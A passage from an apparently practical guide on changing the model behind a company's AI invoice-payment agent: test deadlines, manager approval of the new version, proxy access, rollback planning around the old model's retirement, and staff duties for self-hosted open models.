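2. By 8 June, somebody outside the development team repeats the 300-invoice test with the new version. If a person spends two minutes on each result, the review takes ten hours.
3. By 12 June, the manager approves the new version for payments, approves it only for reading, or rejects it.
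4. On 15 June, the proxy starts accepting the new version for whatever the manager approved. If the manager hasn't decided, payments wait and a clerk makes the urgent ones.

If the new version isn't available before 15 June, the company can't test it in advance, so payment access should lapse on that date and return only after the test.

The company also can't restore the old agent once the provider retires model A, even if it has kept framework X, its settings and its test results. It should therefore record model A's retirement date in its rollback plan and test a second fallback before then, or accept that a clerk will have to do the work if the new agent fails.

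A company that runs an open model on its own computers avoids forced updates and can keep the old weights indefinitely. It also takes over the provider's duties, so someone on its staff has to record each change to the weights and settings and tell the accounts manager before the changed model handles a payment.
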